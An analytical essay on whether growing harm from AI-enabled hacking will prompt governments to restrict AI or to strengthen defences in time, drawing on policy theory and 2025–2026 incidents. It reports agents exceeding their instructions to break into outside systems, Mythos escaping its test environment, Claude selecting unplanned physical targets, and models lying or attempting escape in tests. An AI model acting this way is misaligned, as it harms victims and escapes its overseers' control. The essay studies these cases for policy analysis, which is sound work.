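# Will visible harm from AI-enabled hacking make governments act before a catastrophe?

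## The question and its terms

AI-enabled hacking means breaking into computer systems with an AI system doing a material part of the work, whether or not a person directs it. Difficult break-ins used to take skill and patience, but AI systems now cheaply supply much of both to people who lack them. If AI makes break-ins steadily more common, will governments step in before the damage becomes irreversible?

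On 25 September 2026 a hacker directed a group of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools and little human direction, to attack more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, with no further work from the hacker, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, Forlini reported in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026). The AI fees were roughly $5,000, or about $50 per company. One such campaign doesn't force any government to change its laws, but the low price encourages hackers to run more of them, and after enough campaigns legislators may decide to act. People disagree about whether they ever will, and about whether they would do so before a catastrophe.

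### How a break-in works, and where AI speeds it up

Most break-ins follow the same course. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a primer from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), begins with the search for a weakness, which may be a software flaw, a legitimate feature open to abuse, or an employee who will give away a password. The attacker then finds a way to reach the weakness, such as emailing a malicious attachment, and uses it to get in. This may give the attacker only an ordinary user's account, so the next step is to gain privileges, ideally an administrator's, that allow the attacker to take over other machines and switch off the monitoring. If the victim notices anything, it is the last stage, when the attacker copies data, diverts money, or locks files and demands payment for their return, which is known as ransomware.

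In February 2024, Messieh was still asking whether generative AI could help hackers in *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council. In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study their victims, look for flaws, trick people into granting access, write basic malicious software and sort through stolen data. Those tasks cover nearly all the stages of an attack. The agency expected the largest gain at the beginning, in finding flaws and writing the code that exploits them.

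In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a hacking campaign against roughly 30 organisations by what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that investigators estimated Claude did 80–90% of the work, from mapping the victims' systems to sorting the stolen data by value, while people made the major decisions. Few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords or misidentified public data as secret.

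AI also shortens the time that defenders have. The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known and affected systems getting their repair, and everyone who has not yet installed the repair is vulnerable while it lasts. By the NCSC's account of 2025, attackers already needed only days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. РБК-Україна's *ШІ перетворює кібератаки на конвеєр*, a Ukrainian summary of findings by Google's threat analysts, gives an instance from August 2026: four days after the disclosure of two flaws in a brand of print-management server, hackers used AI to launch a mass attack on hundreds of companies, and gaining administrator rights took them minutes. A firm that installs its updates once a month can lose that race without having done anything unusual. (The same analysts saw more AI-written attack code that simply didn't work, which is a nuisance of its own, since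 defenders have to check it.)

The NCSC's 2025 assessment called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, though it also warned that technical surprise was likely. The campaign of September 2026 ran for weeks without a human operator, so the forecast underestimated how soon ordinary break-ins could be automated. Whether it was wrong altogether depends on what counts as "advanced". The campaign got into one site in twelve, which shows that agents can attack widely but is weaker evidence of what they can do against a single well-defended target.

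Security specialists mostly agree that AI has so far increased the speed and scale of hacking without introducing new kinds of attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects attackers to pursue the same goals faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, quoted by Wilson in *What happened in Black October?* (2026), says that AI has produced no new attack paths, only the ability to apply computing power fast and keep trying. This is still worrying, because a great many systems have stayed safe because nobody had the time to attack them.

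New Zealand's NCSC points out in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that the ability to find flaws also helps software owners, since a developer who finds a flaw first can repair it.

### Why open-weight models matter

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can watch how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make it work), and the maker can't monitor the model's use or recall it. Wilson writes that users can fairly easily remove the refusals built into such models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been retraining open models instead of building systems from scratch.

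Control over closed models is also imperfect. The hacker of September 2026 paid for a mixture of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which is closed. Anthropic can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to, but no order can retrieve an open-weight model from the thousands of people who already have a copy. "Irreversible" can therefore describe the spread of the means of hacking as well as the harm. The harm may be repairable for years after the means are out of anyone's control, and a ban that arrives in those years would apply only to future models.

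The best-known argument for open models comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When an AI agent attacked the company in July 2026, its staff first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. They then fended off the attack with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Forlini recounts.

### Misuse and unauthorised agents

News reports tend to use "AI hacking" for two different things. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. The September 2026 hacker's attacks are a clear example, even though the agents did all the work after the first day, because the hacker wanted to break into those companies.

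In other cases, an agent working on some task exceeds its instructions and breaks into a system it had no permission to touch, though nobody wanted it to. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) mentions that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside websites during tests. The attack on Hugging Face was of this kind, and OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own.

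The two cases differ in whether a person intended the break-in, though the agents may be equally autonomous in both. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, draw a similar distinction when they list malicious use, accidents in organisations and "rogue AIs" as separate sources of risk. The victim may be unable to tell at first which of these has happened, and the data is stolen in any of these cases. But the distinction matters a good deal to legislators, because prison sentences and limits on who may use a model target people with bad intentions. They do little about an agent that a respectable company is running in its own laboratory.

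### A scale of harm

"Harm" can mean an emptied bank account or a failed state, so anyone who claims that harm will force governments to act has to specify how much harm.

The smallest harms hurt individual victims but don't affect the people around them. Forlini reports that in October 2026 an attacker got into user accounts on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money, up to $1,700 in some cases.

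The next level of harm affects whole sectors. An attack in 2025 directly cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million and also hurt its suppliers and the British economy, according to Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*. A parts maker can lose orders because a customer's systems were hacked.

Above that are essential services, the ones that people notice within hours of losing them. In December 2025 an attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and EU member states blamed on Russia's security service, could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter had it succeeded. (Head Topics ascribes neither this attack nor the one on Jaguar Land Rover to AI. The scale measures damage, whatever the tool.)

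Catastrophe is harm so large that institutions can no longer respond to it or recover from it. No hacking attack has done this, so the example has to be hypothetical. Suppose the power fails, phones, card payments and hospital records fail with it, and nobody can reach, pay or supply the engineers who would restore the power. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) describes this kind of cascade, in which linked attacks spread from one sector to the next through supply chains and shared services. It does not show that recovery would fail, which is the step with the least evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "existential" for a catastrophe from which humanity as a whole could not recover.

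Few attacks rank high on this scale. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses, about 612,000, reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, and that leaves out any that victims didn't notice or didn't disclose. The NCSC's review of 2025, as summarised by HSToday, counted 429 active incidents, of which 18 were "highly significant", 50% more than the year before. The two sources count different things over different periods, but the gap between 612,000 and 18 is large enough that the point still holds. An attack also doesn't rank higher just because it has many victims. Hackers leaked the personal and financial details of nearly 2 million people from Morocco's social security fund in 2025, but POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, lists the case under effects on the economy and public confidence, separately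 from effects on the functioning of the state.

### Gradual and sudden harm

Harm is gradual if it grows in steps, with time between them for people to sue, hold hearings and pass laws, and sudden if it arrives at full size. October 2026 had examples of both. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents that month than in October 2025, continuing what one of its executives called "a year-long climb in volume", and that thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in a single day.

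The distinction matters because governments are slow. A legislature can easily spend 100 days on a bill's committee stage. If AI-enabled hacking gets worse by degrees, each bad month can serve as a warning shot, a harmful event short of catastrophe that could persuade people to prevent a worse one. If the first large event is also the catastrophe, governments will have had no such warning to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of sudden harm from biology. The omicron variant of the coronavirus infected a quarter of people in the United States and half of those in Europe within 100 days of its detection, and an engineered disease could be deadlier.

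However, Rapid7's count of incidents rose while its count of severe ones stayed level. Attacks can therefore become more frequent without gradually becoming more severe, and a long run of small break-ins may give very little warning of a large one. A cascade is even harder to anticipate, because the attack that starts it may look much like earlier ones.

### Defensive and restrictive responses

The prediction that governments will act is ambiguous because it could mean a defensive or a restrictive response. A defensive response makes targets harder to hack or speeds up recovery, without restricting AI development. A restrictive response limits the building, release or use of AI systems, and can go as far as a ban.

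Defensive responses were easy to find by late 2026. The British government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the economy, ITPro reports, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) called for urgent investment in resilience. In Washington, a senior Democratic aide in the House of Representatives said on 2 December that incoming members were "feeling the pressure to be responsive". The measures she named, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, were reversing cuts to federal agencies and hiring security staff faster. Part of the pressure came from a nationwide halt to air traffic, which the transportation secretary blamed on a badly configured router. Some proposals are restrictive instead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those saying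 that governments may need to limit the distribution and use of open-weight models.

A government can do a great deal of the first kind and nothing of the second. Much depends on what officials think the cause is. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that organisations have for decades got away with "doing tech on the cheap" and that AI is exposing the weaknesses they left. If that is the cause, the remedy is to repair the computers. Officials who think the problem is that anybody can order a break-in for $50 will want to do something about the models. The two remedies can also conflict, because a rule that keeps a capable model from attackers may keep it from a company in Hugging Face's position too. Even defence is an awkward use of public money, since, as the same aide remarked, it is hard to hold a ribbon-cutting next to some security licences.

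Governments could respond to AI-enabled hacking with new budgets, agencies and repair programmes and still leave the most capable open-weight models available for download. Predicting that hacking will lead to bans is therefore a stronger claim than predicting that governments will act.

There are three positions on what will happen. The first is that AI misuse will cause visible, gradual damage, so repeated hacking will lead to lawsuits, panic and bans well before society collapses. The second is that governments and the public will tolerate these warning signs, misread them or respond too late. The third is that defensive AI will contain the harm, and neither collapse nor bans will follow.

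## The case that widespread hacking would force governments to act in time

People who expect hacking to lead to bans don't usually think that governments are wise. They think that governments give in to angry people who have lawyers and votes, and that AI-enabled hacking will create a great many such people well before it causes a catastrophe. The argument has five premises:

1. Harm from AI-enabled hacking grows in increments, so many damaging but survivable attacks come before any catastrophic one.
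2. The victims are numerous and identifiable, and some of them are powerful.
3. The victims blame AI, and they sue, vote and lobby for limits on it.
4. Hackers threaten officials too, which gives those officials personal reasons to act.
5. Governments restrict AI before the harm reaches the catastrophic level.

The threat to officials adds to the pressure, but the argument depends only on the other four claims, all of which must be true. If each of those is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of timely restriction by this route is about 41%.

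### Who has argued for it

Nobody seems to have set out all five premises in one place, and the people who come closest each leave out or reject part of the argument.

The idea goes back at least to March 2020, when Kokotajlo (2020) asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* He counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people, so an event that left them unmoved would not qualify. One commenter called this a high bar. The commenter expected a long run of failures that would look like malice, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting, and thought these would convince most people of a serious problem. Kokotajlo eventually accepted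 that a series of minor events could persuade sceptics as well as one shocking event could, and that the series was much more likely. The exchange was about AI systems turning on the people who use them. People may draw a different lesson from hacking by criminals, since they can reasonably conclude that the problem is the criminals.

lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, made the case for a strong reaction to a single large disaster. (lc is the pseudonym of a contributor to LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers.) The post answers people who pointed to Covid-19, which killed millions without making governments take pandemics seriously. A pandemic is a natural event, the reply goes, and leaves nobody in particular to punish, whereas an AI disaster would have a maker, quite possibly a technology company that politicians already enjoyed attacking. The post's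 preferred comparison is the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which did not conclusively kill anyone but, on this account, led to regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped being worth building. If the media could blame millions of deaths on an AI laboratory, lc expected "a near shutdown of AI research".

lc did not expect the response to be sensible. It would look like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with new security agencies, larger intelligence budgets and "a war in the wrong country". The post also calls such a disaster unlikely, because an AI system able to cause it would probably be able to kill everyone. So the claim is only that a large enough warning would work, and a reader can accept it while expecting no such warning to come.

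*An AI Realist Manifesto*, an essay that appeared by July 2023, gives the clearest statement of the gradual version. Its examples of early warnings include a company that loses everything by letting a neural network trade for it, a money-making bot that turns to scams and lands its creators in prison, and a badly designed chemical that kills several people. The author expects such warnings to grow until people learn from them, and thinks this will happen before "doom". The author guesses that the largest warning decision-makers could need is the collapse of an entire nation, for instance after bots have exploited its financial system until nobody can use it.

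At that upper limit, a country whose financial system and society had broken down might well have suffered a catastrophe already, and the lesson would come in time only for other countries. The author also opposes involving the government, arguing that the United States has too little capacity to solve problems and tends to create new ones. The essay instead calls for laboratories to slow down voluntarily and for more lawsuits, so it supports the argument about warnings without endorsing bans.

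By the summer of 2026, this view had supporters with some influence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recalled that some security experts had long thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. They also interviewed people who thought that moment might have come. Connor Leahy, the US director of Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of superintelligence, said the people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the incident alone would bring regulation, but thought it might if it was one of several alarming events within a few months. In Congress, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded that independent safety tests and disclosure of security incidents be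 mandatory. A piece from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the summer's break-ins warning shots and asked for a kill switch.

Politicians who call an event a warning shot are partly trying to make it one, so their statements are better evidence of what they want than of what will happen.

### From harm to restriction

Whether harm grows gradually depends partly on how AI improves. *An AI Realist Manifesto* describes sudden jumps in ability as especially dangerous but unlikely, which would mean that weaker systems fail in public before stronger ones exist. Another reason to expect gradual harm is that a ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay and banks that can still move the money, so it has nothing to gain from bringing down a country. This doesn't apply to a state preparing for war, or to an AI agent that isn't after money.

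The victims of AI-enabled hacking can be numerous and powerful. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims, and took administrative control of the infrastructure behind one state's IT systems. AI did about 75% of the work. The victims included a national government and a large part of its population, yet the essay calls the case "wildly under-reported", which suggests that even powerful victims don't guarantee much of a reaction, at least outside their own country.

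Lawsuits might make up for some of this indifference, because a court can act on one plaintiff's complaint even when the public isn't paying attention. A commenter defending *An AI Realist Manifesto* argues that AI executives respond to their own incentives. Covid-19 did not end the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, so getting everyone to care about AI might take a death toll higher than Covid's. But the commenter thinks getting Google's chief executive to care would "only" take a half-trillion-dollar lawsuit against Microsoft over its AI. The sum is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible. A judgment that large would frighten the boards, insurers and investors of other AI companies, who could act without waiting for a new law. But the plaintiff needs a defendant who can pay, and the hacker usually can't. A company that lost customer data to the hacker is easier to find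 and sue than the developer of an open-weight model that the hacker may have modified.

The argument also requires victims to want restrictions on AI, and they may not. Days after the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued to Kahn and Forlini for open models without restrictions. His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial reason to hold that view. Still, he was the best-known victim of AI-enabled hacking at the time, and he lobbied against restrictions.

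Threats to officials could matter more than any of this. After the Hugging Face attack, some people concerned about AI risk argued that earlier disasters are a poor guide because politicians' own lives weren't at stake, so they could usually wait for a disaster before acting. They said AI does threaten people in power, who should treat it as they would a possible war with a rival state once they understand this. On this view, governments might act without a disaster, just as they grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

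Events in 2026 give this some support. Kahn and Forlini report that the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency voiced grave concern after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and that in June the US government briefly imposed export controls on it. A demonstrated capability had prompted restrictions before a comparable harm did. But the comparison with war also weakens the case, because a government that sees a rival's weapon as a mortal threat generally wants one of its own. The United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want nuclear disarmament after 1945 and then built thousands of warheads. TekhneMakre, a commenter under lc's post, raised the same worry about AI, which "looks like the next big superweapon".

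A government that wants to restrict AI also needs the means to do so. In reply to TekhneMakre, lc described a range of possible measures, from approvals like those drug companies need to the far heavier burden on a nuclear fusion start-up, and argued that they would slow research worldwide if most of the leading researchers lived in the United States and Britain. Another commenter, anonymousaisafety, thought that whether rules work depends on hardware. They can work if advanced AI requires specialised machines that only large corporations can afford, but if people can build it on an old laptop, rules will fare no better than the bans on strong encryption, which teenagers now use to send messages. Both conditions can hold for hacking, because developing the most capable models takes a great deal of money, while running a somewhat weaker open-weight model takes much less. Robert Trager of the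 University of Oxford, whom Kahn and Forlini also interviewed, expects governments to restrict open models anyway, and says they would then have to defend the organisations that had lost the use of them: "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them."

The argument is weakest when it moves from large events to small ones. lc's comparisons concern a single, enormous disaster with an obvious culprit, while hacking mostly causes small harms whose culprits are hard to identify. Bucky, a commenter on the same post, agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but worried that a small one would not, and thought small ones more likely. The argument therefore needs to explain how small events could together lead to strong regulation, a problem political scientists have studied for decades.

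### What political science predicts for a series of hacks

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, but Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it precisely. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at nearly the same time. Officials and industries normally know about a problem first and can use the head start to play it down. A sudden event removes that head start, and groups that want change can use the event to recruit supporters. The event changes policy only if such groups exist and have something to propose. Birkland found that earthquakes prompted more serious debate than hurricanes did, largely because a community of scientists and engineers was ready to make use of them.

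Most hacks fit this definition badly. They are common, their victims are scattered, and the hacked company often learns of the break-in long before its customers do and writes the first public account of it. The attack on Hugging Face fits better, because it looked like a new kind of event and drew the attention of officials and the public within days. Birkland's theory gives little reason to expect that one more ordinary break-in will prompt action when earlier ones did not. Under his theory, the things to watch for are a different kind of hack, such as one that cuts off a city's electricity, and an organised group with a restrictive proposal ready when it happens.

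Kingdon's own theory gives more support to the idea that the effects of events accumulate. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He concluded that three "streams" develop largely independently of each other: the problems that officials have come to recognise; the policy proposals that specialists refine for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them; and politics, meaning elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes likely when all three meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Even then, it usually takes a persistent advocate to connect a proposal to the current problem.

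Kingdon observed that a single event rarely puts a subject on the agenda. People can dismiss one accident as a fluke, but several similar accidents close together suggest a wider problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh made much the same point in 2026, saying there were now "enough data points" to show the trend. A series of hacks could therefore create an opportunity for government action that a single hack would not.

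However, an open window helps any proposal that is ready. In Kingdon's account, proposals survive among specialists if they look workable and affordable and fit the values of the people who must approve them. Funding for security staff and requirements to report break-ins meet those tests easily, and officials have years of experience with both. Limits on AI models are newer, and powerful companies oppose some of them. Under Kingdon's theory, repeated hacking is therefore fairly likely to produce a response, but defensive measures have a better chance than limits on AI models. Windows can also close because officials feel that they have dealt with the problem, so a modest security law might use up the opportunity for a stronger one, such as a ban.

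Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a reason to think that years of inaction don't rule out sudden change. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they described how a small circle of officials, experts and companies can dominate a policy for decades, which they called a policy monopoly. It rests on a favourable public image of the subject, such as "this technology means progress", and while that image lasts, the monopoly's defenders can contain challenges. If the image sours, courts, state governments and new congressional committees start to get involved. Each newcomer attracts more attention, which attracts more newcomers, and policy can then change a great deal in a short time. *The Politics of Attention* (2005), also by Jones and Baumgartner, found a corresponding pattern in American budgets, with very many tiny changes and a few huge ones, more of both than a bell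 curve would give.

This theory best supports the hope for sudden bans. If it is right, governments could ignore dozens of hacks and then restrict AI within a year. One sign of such a shift would be the involvement of officials who don't normally handle the subject. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that on 3 August 2026 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general separately demanded that the company preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. But the theory doesn't predict when governments will act, and it is compatible with both long inaction and sudden action, so people who expect bans can cite it whatever happens. It also weakens the comparison with Three Mile Island, because Baumgartner and Jones date the turn against nuclear power to the years before the accident.

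Whether steady hacking builds up enough political pressure to produce a law depends on how fast people forget each attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each serious hack adds one unit of pressure, that there is one such hack a month, and that passing a restrictive law takes three units. If half of the existing pressure fades each month, the total never exceeds two units, so the law doesn't pass even after ten years of hacking. If only a fifth fades each month, the total passes three in the fifth month. If the attacks keep growing in number or severity, and the public doesn't discount them as quickly as they grow, the pressure will eventually pass any threshold, though possibly too late.

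### Which premises carry the weight

The claim that victims will be numerous and powerful is the best supported of the argument's five claims, and little of the disagreement is about it. The argument is much weaker in three other places.

The argument fails if harm doesn't grow gradually. A catastrophic attack with no mid-sized attack before it would prove this, but too late to be useful. An earlier sign would be a widening gap between what AI systems can do in tests and the worst damage hackers have done with them. If tests show models becoming able to disable whole power grids while the worst real attacks remain about as bad as before, then visible harm is a poor guide to the danger, and governments that wait for it will get little warning.

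The argument also fails if victims of hacking don't blame AI or don't ask for limits on it. This is easier to check, because plaintiffs have to name a defendant and trade associations publish their demands. If, after several large attacks, most lawsuits named the companies that lost the data and most lobbying was for security subsidies and better access to defensive models, angry victims would be pushing governments towards something other than a ban.

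The premise that restrictions would come in time needs the most support and has the least. It would count heavily against this premise if several severe hacks led only to defensive laws, or to restrictions that don't cover the dangerous systems. In a comment on lc's post, burmesetheater imagined the government banning the public from buying AI chips while the laboratories carried on as before. A politician could truthfully call such a law a tough response to AI, so the test has to be whether a law keeps capable models away from hackers, and does so before they have those models on their own computers.

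## The case that warnings would pass without adequate action

People who expect warnings to fail can accept that AI-enabled hacking will hurt many people and still doubt that it will lead to adequate action. The public may treat each attack as just another hack, officials may take it as proof of what they already believed, and AI companies that see the danger may keep racing because they expect their rivals to. Any one of these failures would defeat the argument that bans would come in time.

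### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026 a group of writers set out the fullest version of this view. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all humans, would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's understanding, and they want an immediate halt to work on more capable general-purpose systems. They think a warning shot must meet eight conditions to bring about an effective response:

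1. Likely: an event of this kind has a realistic chance of happening.
2. Timely: it happens while prevention is still possible.
3. Visceral: people feel its effects and take notice.
4. Sudden: the harm arrives over a short period, so people are alarmed at the same time.
5. Unexpected: it surprises the people who need to change their minds.
6. Attributed to AI: those people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
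7. Producing backlash: they turn against further AI development instead of asking for more of it.
8. Response available: people with some standing have a workable policy ready.

The writers want governments to act now, so the conclusion that warnings can't be relied on suits them. They also count a warning as successful only if it leads to action that makes a real difference to the danger from superintelligence. A law that kept capable hacking models away from criminals could fail that test and still be the kind of ban the optimists predict.

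Any list of eight conditions also makes success look improbable. If each condition is 80% likely given the ones before it, a single event meets all eight about 17% of the time. But a hacking wave consists of many events, and if ten independent events each had those odds, at least one would meet all eight conditions about 84% of the time. Real attacks aren't independent, because each one changes how people see the next. Much of the dispute is about whether repeated attacks make people more or less likely to act.

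### Applying the conditions to critical infrastructure

The same writers apply their conditions to an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure, such as power, water or banking, which they consider plausible. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, long before capable AI agents existed, and agents have since done most of the work in several large break-ins. But infrastructure companies with early access to strong models might repair their flaws first. Criminals also have reason to hesitate, because holding a pipeline to ransom attracts the authorities' attention and may not pay. The writers therefore think a political or military motive is more likely than a financial one.

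Whether a warning comes in time depends on what a government hopes to prevent. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes it to mean that the agencies no longer thought powerful hacking capabilities could be kept in benign hands. If that view is right, a warning in 2027 could lead only to limits on later models.

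An attack that interrupts an essential service easily counts as visceral. The blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine made little lasting impression outside the security community, but people still remember the petrol queues that followed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which was technically simpler. People seem to react more to disruption in their own daily lives than to the hackers' skill.

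Surprise is much harder to achieve. Experts have warned about attacks on infrastructure for years, and many films have shown them. In November 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates said it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically damaging attack within a year, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site summarising an Axios report. An attack that investors have already planned for is unlikely to change many people's beliefs. The writers think it would have to be unusually severe or involve AI doing something people had thought it couldn't do.

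They are more hopeful about attribution. Attackers already have AI, so they will almost certainly use it in the next attack on infrastructure, and it can leave traces. In the Mexican government case, the attacker's code changed too fast for a person to have been writing it. But traces of AI may not convince the public that AI was the cause. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that when hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, many people suspected AI but nobody publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security firm Claroty then found that, with AI's help, they could write working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. This shows that such an attack was within AI's reach, but the public could just as reasonably conclude that the refrigeration systems were poorly secured.

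The writers expect most of the backlash to turn into demand for defensive AI. Anthropic made this argument after the 2025 campaign, saying that the abilities attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology leaders argued similarly in an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which warned of a "limited window" to defend against AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. If the attacker is a hostile state, that state will probably take most of the blame. The writers concede, however, that people might stop tolerating the disruption if it continued and might conclude that AI defence can't keep up with AI attack, which is close to the optimists' whole argument.

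The last condition, an available response, has no grade because it hardly depends on the event. For hacking, it may matter as much as any other condition, since Kingdon's theory suggests that even a shocking attack would favour defensive measures.

### Growing used to attacks

Attacks can come to seem normal if people compare each one with the last few. A hack that would have caused an outcry in 2020 looks ordinary after a year of slightly smaller ones, and a slightly larger one can then look ordinary too, without anyone deciding that the damage is acceptable. Through this habituation, the gradual growth of harm that optimists count on to prompt action would become a reason for inaction.

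Some language from late 2026 fits this account. 72news.ru reports that more than 50 leaders from government, AI, business and cybersecurity expected cyber threats to become like the weather in 2027. People insure against bad weather and repair their roofs, but they don't hold anyone responsible for the weather. The same month, The Week published *Are we entering a new normal of cyberattack threats?* (2026). These phrases show how experts and editors describe the attacks, and are only weak evidence that the public has stopped caring.

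Around 2010, some people argued that the world would take notice if an AI system lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 systems had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug", according to *Will there be warning shots?* by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence. The article explains that the behaviour was rare and appeared in contrived experiments, and that developers had reasons to play it down. It predicts that people will dismiss each more competent attempt as old news until one succeeds.

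Events before the attack on Hugging Face seem at first to show the same thing for hacking. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts that the Chinese campaign of 2025 made front pages in November, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. In May the security firm Dragos reported that during a break-in at a Mexican water utility, Claude had picked out the systems that run the physical equipment as a target, which the attackers had not planned. In July another firm, Sysdig, described what may be the first ransomware attacker to automate an attack from start to finish. Hardly anyone outside the field reacted to these last three.

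The Hugging Face attack brought the letters from Congress and the state attorneys general. If habituation were the main cause of the earlier silence, this attack should have drawn even less attention than the ones before it. The essay suggests that it drew attention partly because OpenAI itself announced it and stressed that it was serious, while small security firms had published several of the earlier cases. Most officials had probably never heard of those cases, and people can't grow used to attacks they don't know about. The earlier silence is therefore better evidence of inattention, which better publicity can remedy, than of habituation.

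The best reply to the habituation argument is that losses can accumulate even when alarm doesn't. An insurer that has paid for 40 hacks will eventually raise its prices or refuse to cover the risk, even if its staff no longer find hacks alarming. Political support may accumulate in a similar way. *preparing for a warning shot* argues that a concrete incident can make officials willing to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight that were politically impossible before. Even the source of the eight conditions allows that a series of warnings and imperfect laws might add up to effective rules, though it argues there is probably not enough time. But accumulated losses don't favour restrictions in particular, and the insurer would most likely demand better passwords and faster repairs.

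### One event, several lessons

A different objection is that the idea of a warning shot is circular. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot are saying that an event will convince them if it convinces them. When an event does no terrible harm, one observer can call it a narrow escape and another can say the danger was exaggerated. Gwern points out that people draw both lessons from Cold War near misses.

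The essay's main example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft treated them as a bug, users made jokes and songs about them, and similar behaviour in later models was no longer news. Gwern expects most early warnings to look this harmless, since a system too weak to do much damage will also look incompetent when it tries. Investigators of industrial accidents often find the same pattern, known as the normalisation of deviance, in which staff make an error several times without harm, conclude that it is safe, and keep making it until it coincides with other errors and causes an accident.

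Definitions like Kokotajlo's are circular, as charged, because an event counts as a warning only if it changes enough minds. A looser definition, which requires only that an event could persuade people, avoids the circularity but doesn't imply that anyone will be persuaded. The point about harmlessness is weaker for hacking, because a company that has lost its customers' data can't easily say that nothing happened. People can still disagree about why it happened and what to do.

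CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes the Hugging Face attack as a shift "from theory to reality" in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), and expects future failures to be far more harmful. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy journal, also calls the break-ins of summer 2026 warning shots, but emphasises that they were limited and let people learn with little harm. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, is suspicious of predictions of catastrophe. He says that for thirty years people in American cyber policy have repeated a script in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics and Washington acts only afterwards. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026), he adds that influential commentators now use reports of attacks to promote the stories about AI they already preferred. A reader who shares his suspicion could see every new hack as another occasion for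 commentators to repeat the script.

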